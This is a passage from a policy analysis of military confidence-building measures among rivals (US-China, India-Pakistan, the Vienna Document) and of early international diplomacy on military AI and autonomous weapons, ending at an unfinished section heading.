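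The Commission makes it hard to say whether doctrine shaped industry or the reverse. Executives whose companies sold AI and cloud computing helped to define the Chinese threat, then recommended public spending that could benefit such companies. Their assessment may still have been right, since intelligence officials and many academics were also worried about China. The government would also have struggled to write a serious report on AI without people who had built it.

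The Commission proposed keeping the United States at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chip manufacturing, partly by working with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of the machines that make the chips. The US government had already been restricting sales to the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei since 2019, and had persuaded the Dutch government not to allow exports of the most advanced of these machines to China.

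The larger change came in 2022. In September Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in some technologies was no longer enough, and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. On 7 October the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips, parts for supercomputers, and equipment for making advanced chips. Americans now needed a licence to help Chinese factories make such chips. Officials argued that the Chinese military could use the chips to design weapons, plan operations and run autonomous systems. Because of China's policy of military-civil fusion, they did not trust assurances that a buyer was civilian.

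The controls are the strongest evidence for the claim that doctrine leads. Nvidia, which designed most of the chips, wanted to sell them and had warned investors in August that new licence requirements could cost it $400 million in sales in a single quarter. The government put its judgement about a rival's army ahead of that commercial interest. But it was still reacting to the market, since Nvidia had developed the chips for commercial data centres, not at the Pentagon's request.

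The October controls covered chips that reached two thresholds, one for computing power and one of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip redesigned to fall outside the rule. It computed just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. The Commerce Department closed this gap a year later by dropping the data-exchange threshold and relying on measures of computing power.

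## Confidence-building between rivals since 1991

When the US government cut off China's supply of advanced AI chips in October 2022, the two countries' armed forces had largely stopped talking. Beijing had cancelled three sets of military talks two months earlier because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House, had visited Taiwan. American and Soviet naval officers, by contrast, had kept meeting even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Rivals have signed many agreements on confidence-building measures (CBMs) since the Cold War, usually without a leader like Gorbachev who was about to change his country's aims, so their records give a better idea of what CBMs can do by themselves.

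### The United States and China

In March 1996, China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan and the United States sent two aircraft carriers to the area. Admiral Joseph Prueher, the American commander in the Pacific, later told a Chinese naval officer, "I remember wishing I had your telephone number." In January 1998 the two defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. It arranged meetings about safety but, unlike the US-Soviet agreement of 1972, set no rules for ships and aircraft. Kan (2014) describes it as an agreement "to talk about talking" in *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, a report for Congress.

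On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane over the South China Sea, and the fighter's pilot died. The EP-3 landed on the Chinese island of Hainan, where the military held the plane's 24 crew members for eleven days. Prueher was by then the US ambassador in Beijing, but in the first hours neither the foreign ministry nor the Chinese military would answer the phone or return calls. The safety meetings continued after the crisis, and the US government's Office of International Information Programs (2002) described the one held a year later as professional and cooperative.

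The Pentagon then spent four years asking for a hotline. The two sides signed an agreement on a defence telephone link in February 2008, and an American admiral used it that May to discuss two planes carrying earthquake relief to Sichuan. In March 2009 Chinese vessels harassed the USNS *Impeccable*, an unarmed surveillance ship, in the South China Sea. Defense Secretary Robert Gates later said he had not used the link. According to Kan, the Chinese military did not agree to use it in practice until May 2011, after which the Obama administration also used it for routine calls.

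The two governments disagreed about where foreign forces may operate, as well as about safety. China objects to foreign military surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast, while the United States holds that its forces may operate freely beyond 12. At a meeting in Honolulu in October 2010, American officers complained about several dangerous approaches by Chinese ships and aircraft. The Chinese officers replied that American surveillance caused the risk, so another collision would be the United States' fault alone.

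During the Cold War, the American and Soviet navies spied on each other in similar ways, so both gained from rules that made spying safer. Near China in the 2000s, the Americans did nearly all the spying. The Chinese military wanted this surveillance to stop, and rules that protected American pilots would have made it easier. Randall Schriver, a former US official, argued in 2009 that this was why the 1998 agreement had achieved little, and that a new one modelled on the 1972 agreement would do no better.

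China's interests later became more like those of the United States. By 2012 its navy was operating in the waters around Hawaii and Guam without American permission. That year it blocked a regional code for unplanned encounters at sea, but in April 2014 it accepted one. gCaptain's *Pacific accord on maritime code could help prevent conflicts* describes a draft that was not legally binding and specified which coloured flares crews should fire and which English phrases they should use. In November 2014 the United States and China added two memoranda, one on notice of major military activities and the other on rules for encounters at sea, which they extended to aircraft in 2015. China may have agreed because it now wanted to sail freely near other countries. But Xi Jinping also wanted better relations generally when he proposed talks on such rules to Obama in 2013.

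The rules did not reliably change what pilots did. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, more than in the previous ten years. The increase began before Beijing cancelled the talks in August 2022, so the cancellation did not start it. After Xi and President Biden met in California in November 2023 and agreed to restore military contacts, American commanders reported far fewer dangerous intercepts. Chinese pilots evidently could fly safely when their leaders wanted them to, though the rules may have shown them how.

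### Why Beijing cuts contact

In *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), China listed eight responses to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Three cancelled military talks with the United States between regional commanders, between defence policy officials, and on maritime safety. The others stopped cooperation on matters such as climate change, drugs and crime. A Chinese defence ministry spokesman called the measures a "necessary warning", China Daily reported. Perry World House's *The Legacy of the Nancy Pelosi Visit to Taiwan* points out that Beijing chose fields that mattered to the Biden administration. But the White House said some military channels remained open, according to PBS's *China cuts off vital US contacts over Pelosi Taiwan visit*.

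In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and China refused, according to NHPR's *The Pentagon says China declined a phone call* (2023). A Chinese military spokesman said the shootdown had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for dialogue (The Washington Times, 2023). American officials thought a hotline was most useful when the atmosphere was bad, so this explanation made little sense to them.

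The American and Chinese militaries have long disagreed about what contact is for. U.S. Pacific Air Forces' *U.S., China Conclude Bilateral Maritime Talks* (2015) describes the maritime meetings as a way to avoid unsafe incidents. A 1999 Center for Naval Analyses study, summarised by Kan, found that American officers wanted to start with low-level contacts and build towards strategic agreement, whereas Chinese leaders wanted strategic agreement first. Chen Zhou, a Chinese military researcher, said in 2011 that Western armed forces saw transparency as a way to create trust, but that China's armed forces required trust first. The weaker side also had more to lose by revealing its forces' capabilities and limits to a stronger rival.

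Bargaining explains the suspensions better than these differences in outlook. Beijing also cut contacts after the United States announced arms sales to Taiwan in 2008 and 2010. American officials often said they valued the talks, so China could express anger by stopping them, which was easier than imposing trade sanctions or sending more ships. Some American critics thought their government had created this leverage by wanting the meetings too much. But the suspensions did not end the arms sales, so they may have been useful to Beijing mainly as a signal.

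The United States has also cut military contacts at times. It suspended them after the Tiananmen killings of 1989, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld restricted them after the 2001 collision because "it really wasn't business as usual". But American governments have usually tried to protect the safety talks, while China included them among the talks it called off in 2022.

By late 2026 the contacts had resumed. Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026) reported a fourth meeting on crisis communication, held in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Later that month officers met in Shanghai and reviewed a year's compliance with the encounter rules, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). In Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*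 (2026), an unnamed Chinese expert said that regular dialogue could reduce miscalculation, as American officials had been saying for years. But the Chinese announcements presented both meetings as a way to carry out what the two presidents had agreed. If relations between the presidents worsen, the meetings could stop again, and so could the AI incident line announced in September and discussed in Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026).

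On the four-level scale, the US-China measures have affected communication, though with long interruptions, and operating conduct, but only when the leaders supported it. There is no good evidence that they have affected written doctrine or weapons programmes. Kan notes that contact did not slow China's military build-up, as some Americans in the 1990s had hoped it would. In a 1997 study for the Pentagon, Michael Pillsbury found that China's basic view of world politics had changed remarkably little in 25 years of engagement.

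### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have fought several times since 1991 but still keep some of their agreements. In the mid-1980s, Pakistani leaders feared that India would bomb their uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. In December 1988, the two governments signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and every 1 January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of the facilities' locations. They did so during a military standoff in 2002, and again in January 2026, less than eight months after their air forces fought each other.

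The lists of nuclear facilities that India and Pakistan exchange each year are secret, and after the first exchange each side reportedly suspected the other of leaving out an enrichment plant. Satellites can find large facilities, so the lists probably add little information. The exchange has lasted partly because it takes little effort and neither government could gain much by stopping it. Both want their own facilities safe from attack, and they value the exchange similarly enough that neither can use it as leverage.

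During the fighting of May 2025, Indian missiles struck an air base at Sargodha, near hills where Pakistan is widely thought to have stored nuclear weapons. The Indian air force denied attacking the hills, and the International Atomic Energy Agency found no sign of a radiation leak in Pakistan. India seems to have kept its promise not to attack nuclear sites, but its commanders had strong reasons to avoid them even without an agreement, because bombing one might have spread radioactive material or provoked a nuclear response.

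Under another agreement, signed in 2005, each country gives at least three days' notice before testing a ballistic missile. It must not launch from within 40 kilometres of the border or aim within 75 kilometres of it. Ling (2012) theorises in *Confidence-building measures* that a state decides whether to give such notice by comparing what it could gain from surprise with the harm an accident could do. An unannounced missile test brings little military advantage, but a frightened neighbour might mistake it for an attack, so giving notice is an easy choice.

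On 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched an unarmed missile, which flew 124 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, damaging property but killing nobody. The two countries' arrangements did not cover the accident. A 2005 agreement covers tests of ballistic missiles, but this was a cruise missile. A 2007 agreement requires each side to report accidents involving nuclear weapons immediately, but the missile was not nuclear.

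The two armies had a hotline, which their directors of military operations normally used every week. According to Pakistan, India did not use it to warn Pakistan. The Indian government admitted the launch only on 11 March, a day after Pakistan's military described it at a press conference. It first blamed a technical malfunction and later dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure.

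Pakistan did not retaliate, perhaps because relations were fairly calm and a single unarmed missile made little sense as an attack. The same error during the fighting of 2025 could have been far more dangerous. Even with a working telephone line, someone has to discover what happened, tell superiors who may punish them for it, and get permission to tell a rival, all within minutes. AI incidents would be hard to report for the same reasons, and engineers might need days to work out why the software had failed.

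The hotline was more useful in May 2025. On 22 April, gunmen had killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, India attacked what it called militant camps. Indian officials said they told the Pakistani military soon afterwards that they had avoided its bases, but this did not prevent four days of fighting with aircraft, missiles and drones. On the afternoon of 10 May, the Pakistani director of military operations called his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop firing at 5 p.m. Indian time.

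President Trump announced the ceasefire first and credited American mediation. Pakistan thanked him, while India insisted that the two armies had settled it themselves. American pressure and the damage each side had suffered probably contributed more to the decision than the hotline between the armies did. But the armies still had to agree on a time and send it to their units, and the hotline let them do this within hours. Both sides reported violations that evening, but the ceasefire largely held afterward.

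These agreements have had a more lasting effect on communication than the US-Chinese ones, and have changed how the two countries operate in a few narrow areas, such as where they test missiles. They have not restrained weapons programmes. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and have enlarged their arsenals since. Three months after the 2025 fighting, Pakistan announced a new army command for conventional missiles.

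### Europe and the Vienna Document

European states developed the Stockholm accord of 1986 into the Vienna Document, which they first adopted in 1990 and last revised in 2011. The 2011 version keeps the inspections and the 42 days' notice, but lowers the thresholds. Notice is now required at 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, and observers at 13,000 troops. Members exchange information on their forces, budgets and defence plans every year. A state worried by another's unusual military activity can demand an explanation, which the other must give within 48 hours.

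For years these measures were routine, and inspectors from former enemies visited one another's bases. But the thresholds were fairly easy to avoid. They applied to troops in one exercise under one command, so a government could hold four exercises of 8,000 troops at the same time without giving notice of any. In 2017 Russia and Belarus said that 12,700 troops would take part in their exercise Zapad, 300 below the threshold for observers. Western governments thought that tens of thousands more were taking part in linked exercises elsewhere in Russia. The dispute was partly about what counted as a single exercise, which inspectors could not settle by counting soldiers.

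The document also kept the exemption for exercises called without warning. On 26 February 2014, President Vladimir Putin ordered such an exercise, involving about 150,000 troops in western and central Russia. The next day, Russian soldiers without insignia seized the parliament building in Crimea. The exercise drew attention to Ukraine's eastern border while Russia's operation began in the south.

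In early 2022 Russia had well over 100,000 troops near Ukraine. On 11 February Ukraine used the Vienna Document to demand an explanation. Russia did not answer within the 48 hours allowed, so Ukraine exercised its right to call a meeting, which Russia did not attend on 18 February. Russian officials said publicly that the troops were exercising and would go home. On 20 February Belarus announced that the Russian forces on its territory would stay, and Russia invaded Ukraine four days later.

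Russia had complaints about how Western governments treated European arms agreements. NATO members had refused to ratify a revised treaty on conventional forces until Russian troops left Georgia and Moldova, and the United States had withdrawn in 2020 from a treaty allowing observation flights. These disputes may help explain why Moscow lost interest in the system, but not why it could not say what its troops were doing in February 2022. A simpler explanation, based on Ling's comparison, is that a state preparing to invade gains far more from deception than it risks losing in an accident.

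Russia's silence gave other governments some information, though American and British officials were already warning publicly that an invasion was likely. Over its history, the Vienna Document affected how states communicated and how their militaries operated, but for Russia both effects had largely disappeared by the time they were most needed. It was designed to reassure states about peaceful neighbours and could not change an aggressor's intentions.

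In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto (2025) thinks the war has made a new version of the Vienna Document covering AI unlikely. He suggests that states voluntarily apply the document's existing methods to AI instead. They could include AI in their yearly exchange of budgets and doctrines, or show foreign officers how a self-driving armoured vehicle works without revealing its software. If an AI-guided drone strayed across a border, the provisions on dangerous incidents would give its owner a way to explain what happened.

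These proposals are modest and practical, but the document's thresholds would need larger changes. They are based on numbers of soldiers and heavy equipment, so a few hundred operators could practise an attack with thousands of drones and remain far below the 9,000-troop threshold. A threshold based on the number of drones in the air might work better, but governments could stay below it by dividing their drone exercises into smaller ones.

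### What the statistics can and cannot show

Three cases cannot show how contacts usually affect states, so some scholars have compared many cases. Most of the data concern states that are already on reasonable terms. In *Defense Cooperation Agreements and the Emergence of a Global Security Network*, Kinne counts nearly a thousand two-country agreements in force on matters such as training, joint exercises and arms purchases. In a later study, explained in *Five Questions on Defense Cooperation Agreements* (Kinne 2025), Kinne found that pairs of states with more of these agreement partners in common cooperated more in practice, for example in arms trade and joint peacekeeping.

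One reason may be that sharing a partner leads states to align their policies. Japan and Australia both use American equipment and procedures, which makes it easier for them to train together. But they also share worries about China, which could have produced both the agreements and the cooperation. Kinne's result helps explain how networks of friendly states grow, but it is much weaker evidence about whether China and the United States would influence each other's doctrine by meeting more often.

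A hypothetical example shows how misleading this selection problem can be. Suppose there are 100 friendly pairs of states, each with a 5 percent chance of a military clash in a given period, and 100 hostile pairs, each with a 30 percent chance. Eighty friendly pairs and 20 hostile pairs sign defence agreements, which have no effect on the chance of a clash.

| | Friendly pairs | Hostile pairs | Expected clashes | Rate |
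|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 80 | 20 | 4 + 6 = 10 | 10% |
| Did not sign | 20 | 80 | 1 + 24 = 25 | 25% |

In this example, the agreements appear to reduce clashes by 60 percent even though they had no effect. Researchers could remove this error by comparing hostile pairs only with other hostile pairs. In practice, they cannot measure hostility that precisely, and rivals often sign agreements when their relations are already improving for other reasons.

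The University of Tübingen's *Dataset on Confidence-Building Measures* covers 303 treaties and organisations among states with a history of rivalry between 1945 and 2006. According to the university's *CBM Dataset Manual*, it contains 125 rivalries and 5,959 observations, each covering one pair of states in one year. The researchers scored each measure on a five-point scale by how effective they expected it to be, judging from its text. A high score therefore reflects expected effectiveness, and scholars need separate data on clashes or arms purchases to find out whether the measure worked.

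The best evidence that agreements between enemies can have an effect of their own comes from ceasefires. *Scraps of Paper?* (Fortna 2003) tests whether stronger agreements make peace last longer or only reflect how likely peace already was. It uses hazard analysis, which estimates the risk that fighting will resume at each point, given that peace has lasted until then. The analysis controls for other influences, such as how decisively one side had won.

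Selection worked in the opposite direction from the example above. In *Peace Time*, Fortna finds that states usually put more effort into agreements after the wars that were hardest to settle, and that strong agreements still markedly reduced the risk of another war. A crude comparison would therefore have understated their effect. But the measures that helped included demilitarised zones, peacekeepers and outside guarantees, which require much more from states than a hotline does, and a lower risk of war does not mean that either army changed its doctrine.

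Contact can also make conflict more likely. *Deterrence and Restraint* argues that joint exercises between states without an alliance can encourage the participants to take risks and provoke the country the exercises are directed against. Exercises within an alliance tend to reduce escalation, because allies can restrain one another. Most such exercises are between partners preparing to face someone else, so the argument applies mainly to defence diplomacy with friends, which may worsen the security dilemma with rivals.

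Defence agreements seem to affect military spending. Agreements between two countries tend to raise it, while countries in a dense network of agreements tend to spend less. That saving would come from sharing defence work with partners, or leaving it to them, rather than from trusting a rival, so it would not show diplomacy working at the fourth level of the scale.

There is less evidence on whether contact changes what officers believe. Winger (2017), in *Soft power by other means*, argues that defence diplomacy works by spreading norms, and notes that scholars have rarely studied it. *Exporting Influence* proposes that American training of foreign officers creates goodwill, which can lead their countries to vote with the United States more often at the United Nations. A UN vote is easy to count, but it is a much smaller concession than giving up a weapon. To test whether training can also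 change doctrine and weapons choices, researchers would need to track officers after they return home and compare the manuals they write and the weapons they request with those of similar officers who did not go abroad for training.

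## The first diplomacy on military AI, 2014 to 2024

Diplomats first met in 2014 to discuss weapons that could choose their own targets. Their governments had half a century of experience with hotlines, naval rules and notices of military exercises, but the diplomats made little use of it. They argued about general principles for most of the next ten years, and between 2019 and 2024 they agreed on six texts about military AI, none of them legally binding. The United States already had its own rules in Directive 3000.09, and American officials supplied much of the wording of the six texts.

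### The Geneva principles

The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) discussed autonomous weapons informally for three years, then handed the subject to a group of government experts that began work in 2017. The members deliberately kept the group's task vague because they still disagreed about what the problem was, as Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin explain in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, written for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

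In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles. One holds that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained", because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Another, added that year, holds that interaction between people and machines should ensure any use of a weapon is lawful, but does not specify what form that interaction should take. Others call for legal reviews of new weapons and protection against hackers and terrorists. The CCW's members endorsed the principles that November, according to the CCW's *Final report* (2019). The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all attended, and any of them could have blocked the decision.

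Most delegations wanted the principles or the group's report to refer to "human control". The Americans and Australians objected that "control" could mean several different things. They had a point, since an officer who fires a homing missile has decided to use it but can no longer steer it. The Americans preferred "human judgement", the standard already in their military doctrine under Directive 3000.09, and at their insistence the group removed "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from its 2019 report. Brazil and Costa Rica protested.

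Governments also disagreed about which weapons they were discussing. India suggested that the key feature was a machine's ability to learn or to redefine its own mission. Russian delegates insisted in August 2019 that autonomy was not a key characteristic, since many existing weapons had it. China had said in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using, but not developing, fully autonomous weapons, which it defined so narrowly that a weapon somebody could switch off would not count. These views may have been sincere, but the Russian and Chinese definitions would also have excluded most of the weapons their armed forces had or were likely to build soon.

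Many states wanted a treaty. Australia, Israel, Russia and the United States answered that existing law was enough, and Russia and the United States added that more accurate autonomous weapons could help armed forces obey it. France and Germany proposed a political declaration as a compromise. Delegations also disagreed about how long to meet over the next two years. Nearly all wanted thirty days, but Russia would accept only twenty.

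The deadlock continued. In May 2023 the United States and six allies proposed draft articles based on existing law, but the group settled for non-binding conclusions, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an analysis published for the American Society of International Law. Two months later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a treaty by 2026. The CCW's members later gave their experts until a conference in November 2026 to produce the elements of an agreement.

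### The Hague and the Political Declaration

In February 2023 the Dutch government tried a different forum, a summit in The Hague on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), with South Korea as co-host. Nearly 2,000 people came from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). The Dutch parliament had asked in 2021 for work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons, but the summit produced a two-page call to action that covered military AI more generally, from logistics to command.

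Signatories of the 2023 call to action on responsible military AI promised "appropriate safeguards and human oversight of the use of AI systems" and agreed to exchange good practices, as Dutch News reported in *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). Fifty-seven governments joined, including the United States and China. The organisers had not invited Russia. India, Israel, Brazil and South Africa did not endorse the text. Chinese delegates signed but recommended working through the UN, and human rights experts complained that the text did nothing about AI-guided drones, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*.

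At the same summit, American officials presented a text of their own, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The final version, published that November, has ten measures. Endorsing states should, among other things:

- have senior officials oversee AI with serious consequences, including weapons;
- train users well enough to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice without thinking;
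- give each system a well-defined use, and test it for that use throughout its life;
- be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch off a system that shows it.

The Declaration does not require a person to approve each attack. It also does little to help states understand each other's forces. One measure requires developers to keep transparent, auditable records, but only for their own state's defence staff. Steene and Jenks (2023) make this limit explicit in their commentary, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon official, had helped develop the Declaration. Endorsing states promise to publish "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, but with no deadline or format, and a rival would learn more from one year's notices under the Vienna Document.

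Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 countries had endorsed the US declaration on military AI. Two weeks later 47 had, as Vergun reported in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, and by the end of 2024 nearly sixty had. Most of these countries were American allies and partners, and China, Russia and India did not endorse it. An official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty, called the first version "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and saw it as an attempt to undermine the treaty campaign. American officials wanted armed forces to adopt AI quickly but carefully, which one of them called "responsible speed", so they had no reason to propose anything that would slow their own programmes much.

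### Who controls a nuclear launch

The February 2023 version of the Declaration included a pledge to keep people in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. The pledge was gone by November. Steene and Jenks do not explain why, though most of the states the Americans hoped to recruit had no nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* notes that the United States, Britain and France had used the same wording in a joint paper for a nuclear conference in August 2022. American diplomats spent the next two years trying to get China to make a similar promise.

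Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans sent technology specialists from the White House and the State Department, while the foreign ministry's head of North American affairs led the Chinese delegation. The Americans said they raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they complained about American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting.

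In September 2024 South Korea hosted the second REAIM summit in Seoul. Ninety-six countries attended and 61 endorsed a "Blueprint for Action", according to *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). The blueprint, published as REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), went further than the call to action. It names the military uses that need most attention, such as AI-enabled weapons, cyber operations and software that supports combat decisions. It encourages confidence-building measures but does not describe any. It also repeats the nuclear wording of 2022 almost exactly.

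The United States, Britain, France, Ukraine and Pakistan endorsed the blueprint. About thirty countries that sent government representatives, including China, did not endorse it, Lee reported in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*. The organisers again excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred reporters to Xi's Global Initiative for AI Governance and gave no reason for the refusal, Fox News reported in *China opts out of international blueprint* (2024). The state-run newspaper Global Times (2024) accused Reuters and other foreign media of hyping the story.

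The nuclear clause may have been part of the problem. According to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*, the White House had earlier disclosed that China refused to commit to limits on nuclear uses of AI. Yet when Xi and Biden met in Lima on 16 November, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Asia Financial reported that the Chinese government's summary of the meeting made the same point.

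| Date | Text | What people must control | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Joint American, British and French paper | All actions critical to informing and executing nuclear use | Not a party |
| February 2023 | First version of the Political Declaration | The same | Did not endorse |
| November 2023 | Final version | No nuclear clause | Did not endorse |
| September 2024 | Seoul blueprint | The same as in 2022 | Attended, did not endorse |
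| November 2024 | Lima statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Agreed |

The difference in wording matters because actions that "inform" a nuclear decision include detecting incoming missiles and telling the leader how many there are. In the early 2020s China was building early-warning radars and satellites, and the Pentagon believed that its forces were preparing to launch their missiles on warning of an attack. Chinese leaders might have worried that the longer formula would limit how they used AI in those systems. The Lima statement covers only the decision itself, so it would permit software to conclude that an attack was under way and recommend a response, as long as a person gave the order.

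China may also have preferred the setting in Lima, where Xi made a promise alongside the American president. In Seoul, China would have been one of 62 endorsers of a text that repeated a Western formula. Biden had only two months left in office, and Xi may have wanted something that would carry over to the next administration. Chinese officials have not said which of these reasons mattered. Still, China changed its public position after two years of American requests, which is the clearest effect diplomacy had on a rival in this period.

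### The General Assembly

On 24 December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on military AI as a whole. South Korea and the Netherlands had proposed it. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI systems at every stage, from design to retirement. It asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views and report on them, concentrating on uses of AI other than autonomous weapons, which the General Assembly covered in separate resolutions.

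The UN resolution passed 159 to 2, with Russia and North Korea voting against. China did not oppose it, although it had declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint three months earlier. This suggests that China objected partly to the REAIM forum, where, unlike at the UN, the host chooses whom to invite.

In their reply to the secretary-general, Russian officials called human control "an important constraint" on weapons with AI, but opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them. American officials had made a similar complaint about the term "human control" in 2019. Both governments wanted to decide for themselves how much control was enough.

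### The first proposals for confidence-building

Some researchers looked for practical measures that rivals could take even without a treaty. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre made the first detailed proposals in January 2021, in the CNAS study that supplied the narrow definition of a confidence-building measure. Scharre had led the Pentagon group that drafted Directive 3000.09. Horowitz, a political scientist, later joined the Pentagon and worked on the directive's revision and on the Political Declaration. Ideas from the study could therefore reach American policy through Horowitz, without help from a rival government.

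They began with modest measures, such as unofficial talks between scholars, a code of conduct, and public statements about the importance of testing, and considered the risks of each. Shared testing standards, for example, could prevent accidents but might also help an enemy build AI weapons that work. A government would have to decide whether a rival's AI weapons were more dangerous if they were unreliable or if they worked well.

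Their most ambitious proposal was an international autonomous incidents agreement, based partly on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. They also drew on prize law, the old rules for when a warship or privateer could stop, search and seize another ship. Captains then spent months out of reach of their governments, much as an autonomous boat may lose contact with its operator, and clear rules let others predict what the captains would do.

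The agreement would regulate what machines do when they meet, so other states could check compliance by radar without inspecting any software. States could also tell each other when they planned to send autonomous systems into disputed areas, and set up a hotline for incidents. Horowitz and Scharre suggested that a state could act alone by announcing that its autonomous ships would fire only if fired on first. If every state adopted this rule, no autonomous ship would start a fight, as long as the software correctly recognised an attack.

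Confidence-building measures for military AI had drawn some interest in China. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, had recommended them in February 2020, also citing the 1972 agreement. But Horowitz and Scharre acknowledged that dangerous encounters between American and Chinese forces had continued despite the agreements of 1998 and 2014. They also warned that states follow rules only when those rules suit their weapons. Submarines in the First World War could not follow prize law without surfacing, which exposed them to attack, and their captains eventually sank merchant ships without warning.

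In 2023 the discussion turned to commercial AI. OpenAI and a research laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley held a workshop on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and colleagues published its results as *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*. Participants proposed crisis hotlines and joint exercises in which people from different organisations try to make a model fail. They also suggested sharing information about incidents, publishing descriptions of what each model can do, sharing data and test methods, and marking AI-generated content so that a government would be less likely to mistake a fake video for a real order.

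Most of these measures depended on companies, which owned the models and knew the most about their failures. A company can publish a model's test results without waiting for a treaty, but it cannot promise that an army will restrict the model's use. It may not know that someone else has secretly adapted the model for military use.

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, moved more slowly. In the first stage of its project, Puscas sorted the dangers into two groups without yet recommending any measures. The first group comes from the technology itself and includes malfunctions, cyberattacks, and people trusting a system too much or too little. The second comes from its effect on international security and includes miscalculation, escalation and the spread of weapons. A danger in the first group can lead to one in the second. An image-recognition program might mistake a fishing boat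 for a missile boat, an officer might trust it and order an attack, and the neighbouring state might think the attack was deliberate. Better testing would help prevent the mistake, training would help the officer catch it, and a hotline would help the two states talk afterwards.

### How marking an autonomous boat would work

Horowitz and Scharre proposed that armed forces mark their autonomous systems so that others could tell how much the systems do without a person. For example, the crew of a frigate could use the marking to tell how autonomous an approaching foreign uncrewed patrol boat was.

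The two governments would first have to agree on a few categories, such as boats steered by a distant operator, boats that steer themselves but need a person's permission to fire, and boats that can fire without permission. Each boat would show its category with coloured lights, a painted symbol or a radio signal. The frigate's crew could then call the operator of a remotely steered boat and ask for it to turn away. They would give a boat that can fire without permission more room, and avoid anything its software might classify as an attack. If something still went wrong, the record of the signal would help both sides work out whether a person had made the decision.

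Such a system would resemble the lights that ships already show at night when they are fishing or cannot manoeuvre. A fishing boat gains little by pretending to be something else, but a navy might gain a good deal by labelling an autonomous boat as supervised to get closer, or a supervised boat as fully autonomous to frighten others away.

A small amount of cheating could make the markings more dangerous than having none. Suppose a frigate will meet 100 armed uncrewed boats, 80 that need permission to fire and 20 that do not. Without markings, the captain keeps well away from all of them. Now suppose every boat carries a marking, but ten of the 100 markings are false, because half of the 20 boats show that they need permission when they do not. The captain now passes close to the 90 boats marked as needing permission, including the ten that can fire without it.

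Honest owners could also send the wrong signal. Many systems have several modes. A remotely steered boat, for example, may switch to steering itself when an enemy jams its radio link. Its lights would have to change at the same moment, and a radio signal announcing the switch might not get through the jamming. Operators have sometimes misunderstood what their own automated weapons would do, so a foreign crew with only a coloured light to go by would probably do worse.

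Honestly marking boats as uncrewed could even invite attacks, because rivals would know which ones they could seize or destroy at the lowest risk, without killing anyone. In December 2016 a Chinese naval crew seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, and in June 2019 Iranian forces shot down a large American surveillance drone. Both countries would have found it harder to do this to a crewed vessel or aircraft.

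Advance notice of where autonomous boats will operate would avoid some of these difficulties, but it would also help a rival find the boats. In disputed waters, it would raise the question of who is entitled to be there, as American surveillance off China's coast already does. Marking and notice would work best where both navies operate similar boats in waters that neither claims.

### Whether any policy changed

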